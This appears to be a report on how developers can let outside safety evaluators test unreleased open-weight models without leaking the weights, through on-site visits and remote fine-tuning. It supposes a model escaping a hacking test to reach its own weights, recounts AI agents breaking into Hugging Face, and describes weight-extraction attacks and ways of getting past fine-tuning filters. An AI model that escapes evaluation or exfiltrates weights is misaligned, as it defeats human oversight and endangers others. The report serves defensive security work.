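These incidents suggest that a model could also cause a leak itself. Evaluators who test a model's hacking ability give it tools and ask it to break into systems, and a capable model might break out of the test and reach its own weights or the evaluator's credentials. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaving models but concentrate on risks that people create. The main precaution is to store the weights on a different machine from the one where the model works, with no route from that machine to the internet. RAND also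 recommends placing a harmless program next to the weights that constantly tries to copy itself to an outside address. If it succeeds, the developer knows the isolation has failed.

### Which kinds of access add most risk

Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps significantly, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings below are for the risks most relevant to leaks.

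| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and seeing outputs | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

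These are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "merely indicative", not estimates of how often leaks happen. Even black-box access gets a medium rating for theft, because someone can use a model's outputs to train an imitation. That risk is a poor reason to refuse black-box access to a model whose weights will be public in 30 days.

The rating for reading internals covers both reading the weight files, which lets someone copy the model, and only viewing activations through an interface, which does not. The high rating for theft makes sense for weight files but seems too high for activations, so a developer should not use it to rule out activation access in general.

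Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. Much of that risk comes from tampering and the removal of safeguards. But evaluators of an open-weight model are supposed to remove its safeguards, and tampering with a disposable copy does no lasting damage, so the remaining danger is that the altered copy leaks.

### RAND's five security levels

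RAND groups its recommended defences into five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limited to relevant staff, with a log of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights kept only on servers |
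| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and two people's approval for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, the use of secure enclaves |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in everyday use |

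SL2 does not protect against insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer that gives an evaluator direct access to the weights would therefore want at least SL3. But under SL3, no third-party service should have access to the weights, and SL4 bans third parties from both the weights and the protected system that holds them. A developer that followed these rules could not send an evaluator a copy of the weights.

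A company could let outsiders use the model through an interface. At security level 3 (SL3), RAND allows staff to work with the weights in three ways. They can use a small set of approved functions, run any code they like on a machine with a tight limit on its output, or work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND wrote these options for a company's own researchers, but they would suit visiting or remote evaluators too. The approved functions need careful design, because if one returns even a single weight at a time, anyone who can call it often enough can copy the whole model.

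Few evaluators could reach SL3 on their own premises. Its recommendations include a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the organisation's staff if that is more, and SL4 raises the number to about 100. Many evaluators have fewer employees than that, which is a strong argument for keeping the weights on the developer's machines, or on hardware whose owner cannot read them.

RAND does not say which security level any particular model needs. It sees no value in protecting copies of a model that is already public, so an open-weight model needs protection only until its release. Few attackers would work for months and use up a valuable secret hacking method to get a model that will soon be public. Their interest could rise sharply if the developer found a dangerous ability and cancelled the release, because theft would become the only way to get the model. The developer therefore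 has to plan its security for a model that may never be published, and be ready to close the evaluators' access and destroy their copies as soon as it cancels the release.

The levels date from 2024, when RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and said confidential computing on AI chips was not yet ready for everyday use. A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is now developing a working standard for SL5.

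RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach from weights to technical know-how. It describes 44 ways for a company's methods to leak, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. This matters when evaluators receive details of how a developer trained its model. A developer that publishes its weights often keeps its training data and methods secret, so they can remain valuable to a competitor long after the release. Limits on copying files do little to protect this know-how, so the developer has to rely more on contracts and on telling evaluators only what they need to know.

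### Partners who already have the weights

Outsiders other than evaluators often have early access too. Developers typically share unreleased versions of major models with chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD so the models run efficiently on their chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek broke with this practice before releasing its V4 model in 2026, giving early access to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers but not to Nvidia or AMD, according to two unnamed sources. The Chinese suppliers had several weeks to work on the model, according to the version of the report in Virginia Business.

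Chipmakers presumably receive the weights, since they have to run the model on their own hardware to tune it. There is less public evidence about cloud companies, but one that offers an open model to customers on release day must have had the files beforehand, if only for a few hours.

A developer that shares weights with chipmakers has already accepted some risk of a leak in return for better performance, so it can't consistently refuse evaluators just because outsiders might leak the model. It could argue that a large chipmaker has better security than a small non-profit, or that the chipmaker gets the finished model while the evaluator wants a helpful-only version. Those are reasons to choose a more secure arrangement. Having the evaluator work on the developer's own machines, for example, would address the concern about the non-profit's security.

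Early access for partners can also undermine the tests. If a chipmaker leaks the example model on day 10, the developer can no longer act on what the evaluators report on day 28. Finishing the tests before sending out any copies would be safest, but a 20-business-day evaluation followed by several weeks of tuning would not fit into 30 days. A developer could instead ask its partners to meet the same security requirements as its evaluators.

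### How fast a terabyte can leave

Weights are unusual among valuable secrets because they are so large. An employee can memorise a password or photograph a document, but the example model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office connection. At 1 megabit per second it would take about 93 days, roughly three times the 30 days before release.

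Egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a system in a given time, rely on this difference. But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. The example model stores each weight in 8 bits, and RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit copy, which is half the size. Part of a model might also be useful, particularly if the model consists of many specialised sections. To be safe, RAND suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

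| Speed of the connection | Full model (1 terabyte) | 4-bit copy (500 gigabytes) | RAND's safety margin (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 5 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 93 days |

With the safety margin, 1 megabit per second is too fast for the example model. The limit would have to be below about 0.3 megabits per second to keep 100 gigabytes from leaving within 30 days. A looser limit is still useful because it gives the developer time to notice the transfer. A nine-day transfer would have to escape detection in nine daily log checks, while a 13-minute transfer may finish before anyone checks the logs.

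RAND's suggested limits are much stricter. At SL3, for staff who can run any code on the weights, RAND suggests, for example, letting out no more than 1% of the model's size a year. For the example model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, or less than 1 gigabyte in 30 days. At SL4, RAND suggests a limit of 5% a year across all connections, built into the hardware. SL5 caps everything that leaves the isolated network, including disks and paper, at 50 gigabytes a month.

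RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers worked together, or one attacker controlled all their accounts, 50 gigabytes could leave in a month, five times what the 1% limit would allow for the example model in a whole year. A developer should therefore set one limit for all its evaluators together, as well as one for each.

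RAND's experts disagreed about bandwidth limits. Some thought them very useful and easy to work under, while others considered them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Some of the disagreement may come from the different kinds of work people do with models. Text needs little bandwidth. At about 4 bytes per token, a connection of 0.1 megabits per second can carry roughly 3,000 tokens a second, which is far more than an evaluator could read and enough for most automated tests.

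If a model has 100 layers, each producing 8,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, the activations for a single token take up 1.6 megabytes and would take about two minutes to transfer at the same speed. Evaluators who study activations would therefore have to run their analysis where the model runs and take away only the results. RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for this kind of research assumes full access to the weights, so someone would have to adapt it first.

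An egress limit restricts only data leaving the system. Evaluators can still upload unlimited training data and software, so the limit interferes less with fine-tuning. But it works only if it covers every way data can leave. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the developer also has to control the room that houses the machine and what people carry out of it.

### What a leak would cost

The harm from a leak depends on what would have happened to the model otherwise. If the developer would have published the weights even without testing the model, a leak during testing mostly makes them public sooner. The leak does serious damage if the tests would have stopped the release.

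A simple formula makes this clearer. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, d the chance that testing would reveal this, and H the harm averted if the developer then fixes or withholds the model. Let p be the chance that testing causes a leak and C the developer's commercial loss from one. Compared with publishing the model untested, the value of testing is:

q(1 − p)dH − pC

The first part is the harm that testing is expected to prevent. It includes 1 − p because the developer can't prevent any harm once the weights leak. The second part is the expected commercial loss.

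When a closed model leaks, the developer also permanently loses control of weights it never intended to publish. If this loss is L, the formula for a closed model subtracts an additional pL.

The following example uses invented numbers. It assumes a 5% chance that the model is dangerous (q = 0.05) and sets H at 1,000 units, C at 10 and L at 2,000. It also assumes that deep access is twice as likely as shallow access to reveal a danger but 20 times as likely to cause a leak.

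| | Deep access | Shallow access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of revealing a danger (d) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a leak (p) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Value for an open-weight model | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| Value for a closed model | −1.0 | 18.0 |

Deep access is worth almost twice as much as shallow access for the open-weight model, but it is slightly worse than no testing for the closed model. If the other numbers stay the same, deep access is the better choice only while its chance of causing a leak is below about 40% for the open-weight model and about 1.1% for the closed model.

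Developers and evaluators could reasonably dispute every number here, especially the leak rates. But the comparison shows why security practices designed for closed models may be too strict for a model that is about to be published. A developer that refuses evaluators deep access to such a model avoids a small risk of it leaking early but accepts a larger risk of releasing a dangerous model itself.

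This argument fails if nobody acts on the findings. If the developer has already promised a release date and will release the model regardless of what the evaluators report, testing prevents no harm. Only the commercial risk remains, so deep access is worth −0.2. If there is a 50% chance that the developer will act, deep access is worth about 19, half its original value. Before accepting the risk of a leak, a developer and its evaluators should therefore agree on which results would delay or stop the release.

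It also fails if the leaked version is more dangerous than the one the developer planned to publish. Leaking a helpful-only version may add little harm, because people who download the released model can usually remove its refusals. Leaking a version that evaluators had spent weeks training to hack or to plan biological experiments would be worse, since most attackers could not easily repeat that work. The same is true of a version from before the developer removed a dangerous skill. If such a leak caused an extra 1,000 units of harm, deep and shallow access would both be worth about 19 in the example. Evaluators can reduce this risk by deleting specially trained versions as soon as they have recorded the results.

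The chance of a leak may also depend on the test results, though the formula treats the two as independent. News that a model is unusually good at hacking could attract thieves, which would make leaks most likely when the developer most needs to keep the weights secret.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model is dangerous, withholding it would deprive people of a useful tool. SiliconANGLE reported that Hugging Face relied on an open model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, to investigate the July 2026 breach because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests for help.

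Finally, an early leak can do harm even if the developer would have published the same weights later. Before releasing a model that is good at finding security flaws, a developer may give trusted companies time to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. A leak would give attackers the model before those repairs were finished. If GLM-5.3 had leaked on the day Z.ai presented it, defenders could have lost most of two weeks' head start. If losing the head start counted as a loss of 200 units in the example, deep access would still be worth more than shallow access, at 35 versus 19.8.

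## Testing at the developer's premises

Some evaluators work inside the developer's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls them embedded evaluators and argues that they can reach sensitive systems fairly securely while seeing how the company builds and uses its models. The approach is still uncommon, and most outside evaluators of leading models have worked through an API.

### Evaluators who have worked inside AI companies

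The best-documented visits took place at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the agents had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice.

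The investigators received records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data from staff and wait for it. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. The case shows how a visit works in practice, but not whether visitors can retrain a model or read its activations.

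A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). That stay was longer than the visits to OpenAI, but none of them involved testing an open-weight model before its release.

### How a visit works

There is no settled procedure for a visit. A visit to test an unreleased open-weight model would probably begin with a written agreement on which questions the evaluators will try to answer, what they may do to the model and what they may publish. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions and ruled out all others, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

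The developer can also record a hash of the weight files, a short code that changes if anything in the files changes. After the release, anyone can compare the hash of the published files with the recorded one to check that the evaluators tested the same model.

The developer then has to screen the visitors. METR already does some of this work. It checks the background and references of people it hires, and gives them individual training that includes mock questioning about secrets (*How we protect confidential information*, METR, 2026). A developer that wants to run its own checks should do so before the model is ready, because a slow check could use up much of a 30-day testing period.

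Visiting evaluators leave their phones and storage devices outside and are given temporary accounts on the developer's computers. Because the developer owns the computers, it can choose which programs run on them, disable their ports and record what the evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues list similar precautions from other industries, including escorts, on-site rooms for reading documents, and a ban on wireless connections from outsiders' devices.

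Visiting evaluators work in a clean room, meaning a room or a sealed-off part of the network from which they cannot copy anything. RAND's option of an isolated computer in a sealed room would serve this purpose if a member of the developer's staff scanned and loaded the evaluators' own questions and software, which they need to bring in.

Before the visitors leave, someone at the developer reviews everything they want to take. A reviewer can read a draft report and some tables in an afternoon, but cannot read a large file of activations, so files like that should stay at the developer. At OpenAI, the investigators wrote part of their report there. The morning after the first visit, OpenAI sent the draft and some supporting material to the investigators' own accounts.

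Once evaluators leave, they cannot get any material they forgot to request. METR admits that its investigators failed to collect some examples before leaving, and that they were not confident of the exact wording of a message they later added to the report. Evaluators should therefore check their draft against the evidence while they still have access to it.

Finally, the developer takes back the computers, closes the accounts and deletes any altered versions of the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend a checklist for these steps. They consider access to the computers that run a model the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke. If the evaluators may need to return, as they did at OpenAI, the developer can suspend their accounts between visits.

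### Working from a developer's laptop

Evaluators can sometimes work remotely, either on a laptop that the developer lends them and manages, or on their own computers through an account on the developer's internal systems. Either would help an evaluator in London who wants to test a model made in Beijing. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the developer has less control over what the evaluator can record than it would on its own premises.

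| | Visit | Developer's laptop, used elsewhere | Account opened on the evaluator's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the computer | Developer | Developer | Evaluator |
| Who controls the room | Developer | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Easiest way to take data out | Memory, or a hidden device | Filming the screen | Saving whatever reaches the computer |

An evaluator who can run any code could steal weights by displaying them on a screen as dense patterns, like a rapid series of QR codes, and filming them. At 1 megabit per second, it would take nine days of continuous filming to capture 100 gigabytes, the amount RAND considers worth stealing after allowing for a safety margin. Somebody would probably notice this in the developer's office, but might not if the evaluator worked at home. A developer that lends out laptops should therefore limit what evaluators can do with the weights more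 strictly than it would during a visit, or at least watch for programs that read large parts of the weight files.

### Which tests a visit allows

In principle, visiting evaluators can run every test that the developer's own researchers can. They can write their own training code, reward the model for completing harmful tasks, and read or change its activations. Working on site also avoids the bandwidth limits that make activations hard to study remotely.

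Computing power may be the first practical constraint. Running the example model takes about 1 terabyte of memory for its weights. Retraining all of the weights with a common method takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes, because the computer also has to store gradients and other values for each weight. Thinking Machines Lab gives a figure of eight B300 chips for 2 terabytes, so retraining would take 64 chips, compared with four to run the model. The developer may want those chips for its own work in the last month before release. Visitors can avoid most of the extra memory use by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights applied on top of the model, but they then test a narrower range of changes.

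Even reading records can take a lot of computing. METR used an OpenAI model to analyse the agents' records, most of which were extremely long. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the average record contained 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would take about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth in six days. Few non-profits could pay that for each model they test, so the agreement should specify how much computing the evaluators will get and who pays for it.

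Visitors also depend on the developer's staff and tools. They have to learn unfamiliar internal software, and when something breaks they may need an employee to fix it. At OpenAI, filters meant to stop the misuse of hacking skills hindered the analysis until OpenAI gave the investigators a version of the model without the filters. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee as a liaison, but a small developer may have nobody to spare in the weeks before a release.

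Short visits make all of these problems worse. On the first visit to OpenAI, the investigators received the full record of the agents' messages only late on the last day. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and the two later visits led them to expand and revise the report substantially. The process took 28 days from the agreement to publication. An evaluation on that schedule would leave two days before the example model's release, so the evaluators should report urgent findings to the developer during the visit.

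### Test secrecy and independence

The main objection to testing on site is that the developer can watch the tests and learn the questions, choose what the evaluators see, and influence what they publish.

Evaluators find it hard to keep their test questions secret on the developer's computers, because the logs used to detect theft of the weights also record every question they ask. If the developer trains its next model on those questions, the model may score well without being any safer, or it may look less capable than it is if it was trained to fail them.

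One remedy is a clean team, a small group of people who may see sensitive material but may not share it with their colleagues. The developer could restrict the evaluators' logs to security staff who have no part in training models. A clean team can also protect the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. But an evaluator would find it hard to tell whether the developer's clean team had shared what it read. Double-blind evaluation, in which the hardware hides the questions from the developer, relies less on trust.

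If a developer releases its models openly, evaluators can also check whether it trained on their test questions. They can divide the questions at random, take half to the developer and keep the other half secret. Once the developer has published its next model, they can run both halves on their own computers. A much higher or lower score on the exposed half would suggest that the developer had trained on it. With 200 questions in each half, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance, so this would catch only fairly blatant cheating. It would also come too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

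The developer's choice of material can mislead evaluators even if nobody intends it to. By its second visit to OpenAI, METR's team had records of about 285 agent runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The team took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find the run that had produced each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the records covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search that the team could understand. METR estimates that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the message activity. Evaluators of an unreleased model could ask for a similar right to request more data, and use it to check that they had the right version of the model and complete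 training records.

OpenAI could also remove any information from the published report that was not already public, except the investigators' description of the scope and terms of their work. Their private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 of these word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could tell readers whether the cuts mattered. Its report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, because a developer that cut something important would have to accept a public warning that it had done so.

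Evaluators can negotiate better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review confidential evidence. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Brundage and colleagues propose letting developers correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and sending complete reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators. For an open-weight model, evaluators should also secure the right to announce before release that they have unresolved concerns, even if they cannot explain them, because a report published after the weights cannot affect the decision to release them.

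Contracts cannot remove the evaluators' wish to be invited back. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing, but it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigation's scope can also leave gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covered events before and after the period METR examined. METR's investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

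An independent observer from a government institute or a second evaluator could help with some of this by attending the visit, recording what the evaluators asked for and received, and saying publicly if the developer obstructed them. The observer would not need access to the weights or the test questions, so the added security risk would be small. But the observer could not see what the developer later did with its logs.

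### The risk of a leak

A visit does not create a copy of the weights at another organisation, so the evaluator's network security matters much less. The extra risk comes mainly from the visitors. Suppose 100 employees can reach the example model's weights during the 30 days before release. That is 3,000 person-days of access. Three visitors who stay for six days add 18, or 0.6%. Even if a visitor were ten times as likely as an employee to leak the weights on any given day, the visit would increase the insider risk by only 6%. The increase would be larger at a small developer where only five people have access, and larger still if the visitors could get around controls that apply to employees.

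Visitors may be more likely to leak what they learn about the developer's methods, which can stay secret even after an open release. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. METR tries to prevent this by sharing information about each unreleased model only with the researchers who work on it, and by giving the model a codename such as "playful-panda". It also warns staff about less obvious slips, such as putting sensitive details in the name of a calendar event that appears on a meeting-room display, betting on public prediction markets about things they have inside knowledge of, or confirming that they do not have access to a certain model.

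## Fine-tuning and inspecting a model remotely

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model remotely by sending training data and commands to the developer's servers. Companies already sell this kind of service to customers who want to adapt a model to their own work, so a developer can use existing designs.

### How the training works

The clearest example is Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and Tinker does the heavy computation on its own chips. Thinking Machines' *API Reference* lists the main commands. An evaluator would use them as follows:

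1. The evaluator's program sends a batch of training examples. The server runs the model on them and computes gradients.
2. The program tells the server to adjust the model using those gradients.
3. The program repeats these two steps with new examples, often hundreds of times.
4. The server saves the changed model, and the evaluator starts asking it test questions.

The answers come back as text, and the weights never leave the server. Tinker can do this with very large models. In December 2025 it added Kimi K2 Thinking, which, like the example model, has a trillion parameters.

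This arrangement limits evaluators to the commands the developer offers, so they have less freedom than on a visit. But they have more time, and can work with their own tools and without an escort for the full 30 days. A short list of commands is also easier for the developer to check than a visitor's code, so there is less to guard.

### Adapters

Tinker does not retrain all of a model's weights. It trains an adapter using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, multiplied by a constant γ:

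W′ = W + γBA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many as W, and training changes only these. An adapter of higher rank can learn more but has more weights, about 3% as many as W at rank 128.

According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. One server can also hold many adapters for the same model, so several evaluators can share a single copy of the weights.

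The developer should keep the adapters on its servers too. If the 0.4% figure held throughout the example model, a rank-16 adapter would contain about 4 billion weights and take up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Downloading one would use most of the 10 gigabytes a year allowed by RAND's suggested egress limit. An adapter that removes refusals or improves hacking skills is useless without the model it was made for, but anyone who had a copy could use it as soon as the developer published the weights.

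### From uploaded examples to activations

The simplest remote services offer only supervised fine-tuning. The user uploads a file of questions with the desired answers, and the service trains the model to answer similarly. OpenAI has sold this for some of its closed models but is winding it down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Cloud platforms still offered similar services for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude when the software company Tessl wrote about OpenAI's decision. A developer that doesn't sell fine-tuning would have to set up a service for its evaluators, ideally before the 30 days begin.

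Tinker also supports reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI relied on most in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. The model attempts a task, the evaluator's computer scores the attempt, and the server uses the score to adjust the adapter. The evaluator can keep the scoring program, any answer key and, in a hacking exercise, the simulated network that the model attacks. But the developer's servers process everything the model reads and writes, including the questions.

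Evaluators who want still more control can write their own loss function. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains how Tinker manages this without receiving the function. The server first returns the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gives to each token in the training text. The evaluator's computer uses these to calculate the loss, and also how quickly the loss would change if each log-probability changed. It sends these rates, g₁, g₂ and so on, back to the server, which then trains on a simpler formula:

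g₁ log p₁ + g₂ log p₂ + …

With the rates held fixed, this formula has the same gradient as the original loss, so it changes the adapter in the same way. For example, suppose the loss is the square of a single log-probability, which is currently −2. The square changes at a rate of −4 at that point, so the server trains on −4 times the log-probability.

The method takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss function and up to three times as long. It also works only for losses that depend on the model's probabilities, so an evaluator could not use it to reward or penalise a certain pattern of activations.

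For that kind of work, evaluators need an interface to the model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service backed by the US National Science Foundation, provides one for open models. Researchers write an experiment using NNsight, a free software package that sends it to servers already running the models. The experiment can read the activations at a chosen layer, replace them before the model continues, and compute gradients. The server returns the results the researcher asked to save.

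NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models of up to 405 billion parameters. NDIF says it aims to let people probe and customise a large model "without taking custody of the weights". However, the NNsight software can give users the model's parameters. This is harmless when the weights are already public, but a developer using NNsight for an unreleased model would have to block that access.

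### Use before a release

On 6 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter open-weight model, and let developers fine-tune it remotely through Tinker before publishing its weights. The weights were due the following week, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. The offer was for customers, not safety evaluators, so it doesn't show that anyone used Tinker to look for dangerous abilities. But a company that lets customers fine-tune an unreleased model can hardly call the same access too risky for evaluators, and it could give them that access a few weeks earlier.

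The evidence from other systems is less direct. OpenAI fine-tuned the version of gpt-oss that SecureBio tested before release. OpenAI's commercial service covered models that were already on sale. NDIF hosts only public models, so it shows that remote work on activations is feasible but not that a developer would allow it on a secret model. NDIF also wasn't built to keep weights from its own users, which is the main protection an unreleased model would need.

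### What an interface can reveal about the weights

A model's outputs depend on its weights, so they can reveal information about the weights even if the files never leave the server. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could work out part of a closed model by sending it ordinary requests.

Just before a language model picks a token, it produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer turns this list into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In one Llama model, it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every set of 32,000 logits is therefore a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker who collects the logits for more than 4,096 prompts can count the patterns to learn the length of the hidden state, known as the model's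 width. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover the last layer, apart from an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

The companies' APIs returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but a feature called logit bias let users make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues used it to bring other tokens into the results, a few at a time, until they could reconstruct the full set of logits.

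With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the last layers of those two versions would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

The last layer contains a small share of a large model's weights. If the example model had a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its last layer would have 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

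OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Possible defences include removing logit bias, adding noise to the logits, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with a request for probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much when it can't use both together. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal only the log-probability of the token the model chose. The paper shows that even this reveals something about a model's size, especially when combined with the model's response time.

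A more powerful attack needs much deeper access. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) assumes an attacker who can feed any numbers into one block, one of the repeated units that make up most of a language model, and read the numbers that come out. The attack recovered weights that made a copy of the block behave almost exactly like the original.

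| Study | What the attacker needs | What the attack recovers | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Logit bias, and preferably token probabilities | Exact width and the last layer | $1 to $800 for the width |
| Ellis and colleagues | The log-probability of each chosen token, and response times | Estimates of width (off by 23% on average), depth and total size (off by about 53%) | More than 200 billion tokens |
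| Zheng and colleagues | Control of a block's inputs and a view of its outputs | A working copy of one block with up to about a million weights | One query for every two to four weights |

Nobody in these studies copied a whole commercial model. Even estimating a model's width and size would be expensive, since 200 billion tokens at $1 per million would cost $200,000. An attacker would gain very little from spending that on the example model, because its developer will publish the exact dimensions within 30 days.

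The results from Zheng and colleagues matter more for interfaces that let evaluators replace activations, but the attack is far from practical. The blocks in the experiments were small and artificial, and the example model has about a million times as many weights. In the 16-bit tests, each answer contained 256 numbers of 2 bytes, so the attack received at least 130 bytes for every weight it recovered. At that rate, copying the example model would require downloading 130 terabytes, and an egress limit designed to protect one terabyte would stop the download. Zheng and colleagues also describe another group's attack, which recovers small models with several layers but relies on much more precise arithmetic than real models use.

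A badly designed interface could leak weights much faster. Suppose evaluators could choose the numbers that enter a single weight matrix and read the numbers that leave it. An input with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else would return one row of the matrix, so 8,192 such requests would copy a matrix with 8,192 rows. The developer can prevent this by allowing access only at certain points between blocks. It can also run the analysis on its own servers and return only the results, such as how often a probe for deception was right.

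The defences that companies adopted after 2024 can hinder legitimate tests that use logits. An evaluator who extracts the example model's last layer would have it at most 30 days before anyone could download it, so the developer should be willing to provide logits, at least to evaluators it has vetted.

### Imitating the model

A competitor can also try to copy what a model does without learning its weights. In distillation, the competitor collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to give similar ones. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from attempts to recover a model's weights or design. The imitation has different weights and may do worse on anything its training data didn't cover. But distillation needs only ordinary answers, so hiding logits and activations does not prevent it.

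Distillation is also hard to detect. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each request may look innocent, and that suspicious patterns emerge only over many requests. An evaluator's requests can look like distillation, because a thorough test may involve tens of thousands of varied requests in a few days. A developer that uses software to block suspicious accounts should agree with the evaluators beforehand on how many requests they will send.

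Distillation by evaluators is a small concern for a model that is about to become public, because other developers will soon be able to train on its answers. For example, Thinking Machines Lab used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training the first Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The concern becomes serious if the developer cancels the release because it judges the model too dangerous, since the evaluators may still have thousands of the model's answers. Answers from versions that the evaluators trained to be better at hacking or biology would be the most sensitive. The contract should forbid evaluators from training other models on the answers and set a deadline for deleting the answers.

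### Filters, settings and speed

Commercial fine-tuning services were not built for safety testing, and some of their protections, most obviously filters that reject harmful training data, make it difficult. To find out what a malicious user could train a model to do, an evaluator has to use harmful examples, which these filters are designed to block. If the evaluator trains only on data that passes the filter, the model may look safer than it is, because people who download the weights can train on unfiltered data.

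The filters provide fairly weak protection. *TamperBench* cites several studies in which researchers disguised harmful training data well enough to get past them. Evaluators could do the same, but they would waste time beating the filter and learn less about the model.

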